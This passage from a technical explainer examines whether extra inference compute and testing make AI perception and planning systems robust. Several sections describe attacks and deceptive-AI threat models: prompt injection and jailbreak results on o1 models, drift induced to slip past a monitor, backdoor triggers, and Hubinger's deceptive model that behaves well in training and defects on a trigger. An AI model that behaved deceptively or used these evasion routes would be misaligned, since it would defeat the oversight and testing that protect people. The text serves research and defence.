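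Researchers often check a defence for signs of unusable gradients, such as a one-step attack that works better than a longer one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a random defence can pass all five standard checks and still owe its apparent strength to unusable gradients.

One use of extra compute does come with a proof. Randomised smoothing, a 2019 method, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no change smaller than

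$$\rho = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority label, however much computation the attacker uses. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

The guaranteed radius is small, though. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence when 100 copies all get the same label. With 100,000 copies, which take a thousand times the computation, it is about 0.95. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one brightness level is a change of size 1.52, which is outside even the larger radius. A visible patch would usually be far outside it.

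### Models that keep learning in use

In test-time adaptation, the system spends the extra computation on updating the model. After each image or batch, it adjusts some of the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss that needs no labels:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{self}}(x_t;\theta_t)$$

One version is test-time training, which *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a way to improve performance when test data differ from training data. A common loss for this training is the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is low when the model is confident. In fog, lowering the entropy can move the boundary between two classes to where it should be, in the gap between foggy pedestrians and foggy empty roads.

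But because the model learns from its own answers, it can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a recogniser reduces each frame to one number, about 0 for an empty road and about 10 for a pedestrian, and reports a pedestrian above a threshold of 5. To become more confident, it moves the threshold 0.001 away from each new frame's number. On an empty road, every frame raises the threshold. After 5,000 frames, less than three minutes at 30 frames a second, the threshold reaches 10. The recogniser then misses about half of all pedestrians, and each miss raises the threshold further.

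Real methods usually make smaller changes when the model is already confident, so the drift would be slower. The danger is greatest on hard images, where adaptation also seems most useful.

An attacker could cause the same drift deliberately by presenting the camera with images that score slightly below the threshold. The recogniser would correctly label each one as an empty road, so a monitor that looked for wrong answers would find none until a real pedestrian appeared. The threshold also stays shifted after the images are gone, whereas a patch stops working when it leaves the camera's view.

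Engineers can limit the damage by regularly restoring the original weights, limiting how much they can change, or retesting the updated model on a few stored images with known labels. Each method either restricts adaptation or requires more computation. Adaptation also makes the tests done before release less reliable, because the cars no longer run the model that the engineers tested. After a week in different cities, two cars may be running different models.

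### Reasoning as a defence

Language models can use extra computation to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers. A longer passage made the attack more successful, but at any given length the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned more. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings. Human attackers needed 11 attempts on average to get the model to break a content rule at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest.

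Reasoning helped much less when the rule was ambiguous, because attackers could rephrase a forbidden request until answering it was arguably allowed. The researchers also found that attackers could sometimes make other attacks easier by prompting a model to reason less, the opposite of a latency attack.

Images were harder to defend. The researchers tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to mislead other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39%, a difference of 14 photographs. Attacks designed for o1 would probably have worked better.

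### Why the vision model has to be robust first

McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model still represents the attacked image reasonably well. In one of their examples, a vision-language model without special training described an altered photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When they gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, it chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The description didn't mention the bird, so Claude could not recover it by reasoning longer.

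The experiments compared three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA. The original had no training on attacked images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. The table combines three tests. In the first, the image contained an insulting sentence, and a white-box attack tried to make the model repeat it. The attacker's loss measures how unlikely the model is to output that sentence, so a higher loss is safer. The second test counted the steps a stronger white-box attack needed to make the model misjudge an object's shape, colour or texture. The third measured accuracy on Attack-Bard with and without step-by-step reasoning.

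| Model | Attacker's loss, without / with a protective instruction | Attack steps needed, without / with the instruction repeated five times | Attack-Bard accuracy, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 / attack succeeded | 6.2 / 7.4 | 38.0% / 44.5% |
| FARE | 7.0 / 7.2 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 12.4 / 21.1 | 25.4 / 63.2 | 62.0% / 73.0% |

The instruction clearly helped Delta2 most, but the second test is weak evidence about perception. In the published example, the instruction told the model that the ball in the picture was round and that it should believe the text over the image, and a car has no such text. Most of Delta2's gain came from giving the instruction once, which raised the number of attack steps to 50.8, and the further rise to 63.2 is within the margin of error. An attack of 63 steps is also not much harder to carry out than one of 25.

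The Attack-Bard test is closer to what a camera system needs, but the pattern is weaker there. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2. The difference between LLaVA's gain and FARE's was only six photographs. McDonald and colleagues used a strict threshold, so they don't count LLaVA's gain as significant. Results from two much larger models that weren't trained on attacked images support their explanation better. In a harder test with 1,000 possible labels, reasoning raised accuracy on the attacked images from 27% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13% to 18% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B. InternVL 3.5 gained significantly from thousands of words of reasoning only after the researchers trained its vision component on attacked images.

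The results suggest that engineers should make the vision model robust before considering longer reasoning. Delta2 without reasoning scored 62% on the attacked images, well above LLaVA with reasoning.

### When the intermediate steps are visible

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text tests on 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When they judged only the final answer, more reasoning usually helped. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest.

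The result reversed when they judged the reasoning itself. For another model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has a chance of at least $p$ of containing something harmful, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The model may later reject the harmful text, so the final answer can improve while the reasoning gets worse.

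Wu and colleagues stress that this is not always a practical risk. It matters if an attacker can read reasoning that contains a secret, or if the system acts before it finishes reasoning, for example by calling another program. A driving system that began to brake or steer on a provisional conclusion would have the same weakness, even if the model corrected itself a second later. None of these tests used a vehicle or a camera, so they show how the failure could arise but not how common it would be.

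### Which errors extra compute removes

Suppose a recogniser mislabels 10% of images in a single run. If every error is random and independent, taking the majority vote of five runs reduces the error rate to 0.9%. If the recogniser mislabels the same 5% of images on every run and its other errors are random, the majority vote is still wrong 5.1% of the time, and more runs cannot bring the rate below 5%.

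Extra compute is most useful against errors that vary from run to run, such as those caused by a search that started in the wrong place or an unlucky random draw. Longer reasoning can also remove some consistent mistakes, such as following an instruction planted in the input, when the model has the right information but uses it badly. Extra compute cannot recover a detail the camera did not record, or let a generator produce a cyclist it never learned to represent. A strong attack can also make the wrong label the most common one across runs.

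Engineers can tell which kind of error they have by rerunning the failed images with new random numbers and more steps. If the same images keep failing, the system needs better training data, a more robust model or another sensor. Even where extra compute helps, it can introduce failures that a single pass would avoid. Purification can redraw an object, adaptation can carry one image's error into the next, and visible reasoning can expose a step that the model later discards. Any of these methods can also delay the answer until it is too late to use.

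## Searching for failures before and after release

A recogniser can pass every test and then fail in its first week of use, even if its weights never change, because a fleet processes far more images than any test contains. Attackers and planners may also search much harder than the testers did for particular inputs or actions.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a recogniser processes $n$ independent test frames without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

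$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million clean frames therefore allow a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. A thousand vehicles that each process 10 frames a second for 10 hours a day handle 360 million frames daily, so they could produce up to about 1,080 bad frames a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't establish that.

Consecutive frames are not independent, which makes the limit much weaker. A million frames at 10 frames a second cover only 28 hours of driving. If a typical scene lasts 10 seconds, the test contains only 10,000 scenes, so for a recogniser that fails for whole scenes at a time, the limit is 3 in 10,000 scenes. The fleet passes through 3.6 million scenes a day, so the limit is still 1,080 failures a day, but each failure can now last up to 100 frames. A tracker can fill in one missed frame, but it can't follow a pedestrian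 whom the recogniser misses for ten seconds.

The effective sample shrinks further when failures depend on something that changes slowly, such as the weather. If testers recorded all their frames on 20 separate days, and the recogniser fails only under a low winter sun, they can't rule out failures on up to 14% of days. Recording from more cars on the same 20 days would hardly help.

Choosing among versions also weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a recogniser, each on a million new frames, and every version has a true failure rate of 3 in a million. Each version has only a 5% chance of completing its test without a failure, but the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If the engineers release that version and report only its result, the test will seem far more convincing than it is.

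### How many miles a test drive needs

For rare and severe failures, even independent tests would take an impractical amount of driving. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

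Fleets have since grown. Four thousand taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 300 million miles in 18 months. But they would drive those miles after release, with passengers on board, and the earlier miles might no longer count after each software update.

Measuring the rate of common events takes fewer miles. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, one participant calculated that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare overall crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry suburban roads would provide little evidence of how the cars perform in snow.

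In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message to the same list, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues argues that the problem leaves out what engineers knew before the first test drive. Suppose a car is either safe or has a fault that causes a crash once per million miles on average. If the engineers start out 90% sure that it is safe, a million miles without a crash reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to 4%. If they start out 50% sure, the same miles reduce it from 50% to 27%. This calculation is more realistic than treating the car as a complete unknown, but its result depends heavily on a starting judgement that may be hard to defend.

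### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean test contains more information if it records how close each input came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such information to predict what language models would do across many more requests than the test contained. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the first attempt is harmless. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest requests, approximately,

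$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and they fitted $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a $10^{-8}$ (1 in 100 million) probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a $10^{-4}$ probability. The exponent halves between the riskiest request in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 would have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a probability of $10^{-1}$, or 10%. Running each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer.

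Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

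The same idea might work for cameras. A recogniser gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but engineers could measure how often it fails when they randomly vary the noise, brightness or position of an object. They would have to check whether the riskiest images follow a similar curve. The method also assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. A forecast based on clear-weather frames doesn't cover failures in smoke like that at the Zoox fire scene, or attackers who change their approach after each attempt.

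### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Testers can find failures much faster by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. A failure meant that the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell over.

A well-trained agent fails too rarely for anyone to learn a pattern from its failures, so Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the pose of the body). To test the final agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table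 gives the number of runs needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Aim of the test | Random testing | Directed testing |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car: estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

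Random testing needs more than 300,000 runs of the humanoid for a 95% chance of finding even one failure, which is more runs than its entire training took. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36 against each other.

Directed tests contain too many hard cases, so the raw share of failures exaggerates the true rate. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues weighted each result by how common its starting condition is in normal use compared with the test:

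$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if not, $p$ is the density of the starting condition in normal use, and $q$ is its density in the test. A failure from a pose that is 100 times as common in the test as in normal use counts as one-hundredth of a failure.

The speed-up depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the prediction network may direct the test away from that weakness. A simpler method, which reran every situation that had caused a failure in training, often worked well but had a similar problem: one humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others. The search also covered only starting conditions that the usual distribution could produce, so it would not have found a failure on an entirely new kind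 of track.

Building on this work, Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of several models that write requests should get more of the search compute. For a camera system, testers could search a GAN's noise vectors for realistic frames that the recogniser mislabels, much as attackers do with patches. But the search would miss failures on any content the generator has dropped.

### When the attacker searches longer

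Suppose each try in a search has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding a particular weakness. A tester who makes a million tries has about a 10% chance of finding it. An attacker who makes 100 million tries on the same recogniser will almost certainly find it.

The tester also has to find every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. If a recogniser has 20 weaknesses and the tester has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all 20 is 12%. The tester usually stops at release, but attackers can continue for years, with cheaper processors and newer methods. Similarly, many of the defences in the previous section looked strong because the first tests against them used too little computation.

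A manufacturer testing its own model can use the model's weights, training history and weaker versions, which outsiders usually don't have. In the humanoid test, such information cut the number of runs from 110,000 to 33. It could therefore outweigh a large difference in compute if the manufacturer uses it before an attacker obtains it.

### Inputs that testers cannot produce

Engineers can add the failures they find to the training data and retrain the model. Some AI safety researchers have argued that this method can miss certain harmful inputs no matter how long the search runs, because nobody can produce those inputs before release.

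Evan Hubinger develops this argument in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, with an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. A model could behave well until its input contained those factors, and behave badly from then on. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but a tester could not construct the input. If someone published the factors later, the model would start to fail in use. Hubinger extends the point to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. He also suggests that a model trained on web text could use the date as a simpler signal that its training is over.

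Hubinger is mainly concerned with a model that has its own aims and behaves well in training in order to pass. He distinguishes this from a model that simply fails at random with a small probability. For the random case, he assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before training starts. After $m$ steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next $n$ steps then works out as

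$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million steps without a failure, the model has a 1% chance of failing in the next 10,000 steps and a 99.7% chance of failing in the next 360 million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative. The risk is lower if it takes several failures in a row to cause harm, as with a tracker that can bridge a missed frame. The formula also assumes that training and use are statistically identical, and a model that looked for differences between them would exploit that assumption.

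This argument applies only partly to perception. An ordinary recogniser has no goal of passing its tests, and training on road images does not reward learning to check prime factors. Most visual conditions are also easy to produce once someone has thought of them. For example, an engineer concerned about snowploughs can photograph one or add one to an existing image.

Some inputs, however, are unavailable because they don't exist yet. Testers can't photograph next year's ambulances, or the view through a particular lens after five years of wear. They can simulate both, but they have to guess what will change, and any images they produce with a generator will be based on old photographs.

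A trigger planted in the training data is closer to Christiano's example. Suppose an attacker has taught a recogniser to ignore anyone standing next to a certain 8 by 8 grid of black and white squares. Trying all $2^{64}$ such grids at a billion a second would take 585 years. But a neural network would probably respond slightly to grids that nearly match, which would guide a gradient-based search, whereas a wrong factor of RSA-2048 provides no such guidance. Vision-language models complicate this, because a model that reads text could in principle respond to a date or a code phrase on a sign.

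Hubinger also describes a model that behaves acceptably only because it lacks the time or information to find a worse strategy. If a driving system reasons before it acts, engineers should therefore test it with at least as much reasoning as it will use on the road, because a test with less might not reveal how it will behave there.

Hubinger's proposed remedy, also based on an idea of Christiano's, is to let the tester describe a harmful input without producing it. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is and how the model would respond. Hubinger considers the central unsolved problem to be understanding a model's internals well enough to make these estimates. Engineers could try something similar with a recogniser by changing its internal features directly, without making an image. Some of the resulting failures would be false alarms, because no real image would produce those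 features.

### How a planner selects errors

A planner that scores many actions with a learned model can find the model's errors without any attacker, because the action with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been scored too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. In one of its examples, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment rises to 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

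If all the options are equally good, this disappointment does no harm, because any other choice would have turned out the same. In a correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Searching more becomes dangerous when the model's errors are largest for the worst options.

For example, suppose 99% of the paths a planner considers are safe. They have a true value of 0, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are dangerous and lead through a part of the image that the camera captured badly. Their true value is −3, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the chance that the planner chooses a dangerous path.

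| Paths compared | Chance of choosing a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

The model and the share of dangerous paths are the same in every row, but with more candidates, the planner is more likely to find a dangerous path whose score is far too high. An image restorer could create such scores by removing a pedestrian from the frame, since every path through that person would then look clear.

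Real errors are rarely independent. A thousand neighbouring paths through the same image may share most of their errors and behave more like 20 independent options, and an error that affects all of them equally does not change which path the car chooses. The normal formula then overstates the effect. But a car that compares 1,000 paths ten times a second makes 36 million predictions an hour, so even very rare errors have many chances to influence its driving.

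### Measured errors in learned planners

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a planner that uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The planner controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal in a maze. It received the goal as an image and adjusted its actions by gradient descent until the predicted outcome resembled that image. To compare the predictions with actual outcomes, the researchers reset the simulator to the same state and carried out each plan.

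The first 10 steps of gradient descent reduced the actual distance from the goal (measured between image features) from 25.3 to 23.0. The actual distance was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, so most of the later computation lowered only the prediction, and the gap between the predicted and actual distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the model could choose the best of eight plans. They compared plans from a long gradient search, action sequences from the training data, and proposals from a separate network that had learned which actions lead to which goals.

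| Source of the eight plans | Model picks the best (chance: 12.5%) | Actual distance after the chosen plan | Average overoptimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same model ranked ordinary plans fairly well, but it ranked plans that a search had optimised against it no better than chance. The optimised plans still got closer to the goal than the recorded actions, which the researchers had selected without regard to the goal, so the search was useful. Choosing among 100 proposals without gradient search gave an actual distance of 20.2 on the states from the first experiment, better than gradient search achieved at any length tested.

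More search helps when a planner fails only because it hasn't found a good action. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished search failures from scoring failures by having the planner's model score a solution they knew to work. If this solution scores higher than everything the planner tried, the search failed to find it. If one of the planner's failed plans scores higher, the scoring is at fault.

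On a task in which a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the scoring was at fault because the model's predictions were inaccurate. In one case, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open. When Jia and colleagues applied the scoring rule to images of the actual outcomes, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94, but on the model's predictions its AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. A search four times as large brought the robots closer to their goals only where the search had been the problem. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging similar recorded actions without the model solved 127, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87.

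The type of failure also depended on the model's precision. When Jia and colleagues stored the block-pushing models with fewer bits, most failures became scoring failures. Compressing a model to fit a small processor may therefore cause a search that used to help to find the model's errors instead. Engineers who test a planner with the full model but install the compressed one could miss this change.

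*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) also found that a wider search raised success while the score stayed the same. On a maze task, success rose from 77.1% with a single plan to 91.0% when the planner could revise its plan after new observations. Replanning limits how long the planner relies on any one mistaken prediction, but it comes too late if the first action causes a collision.

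All of these experiments used simulators, where researchers can rerun a plan from the same state. On a real road, engineers could instead check the chosen path with a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, the second estimate of the winning option would be zero on average, which would reveal the whole overestimate. Two models that learned from the same images probably share many errors, so a radar-based check would be more useful than a second camera network. The check also has to stay outside the search, because a planner that looks for paths that score well with both models will tend to find the errors they share.
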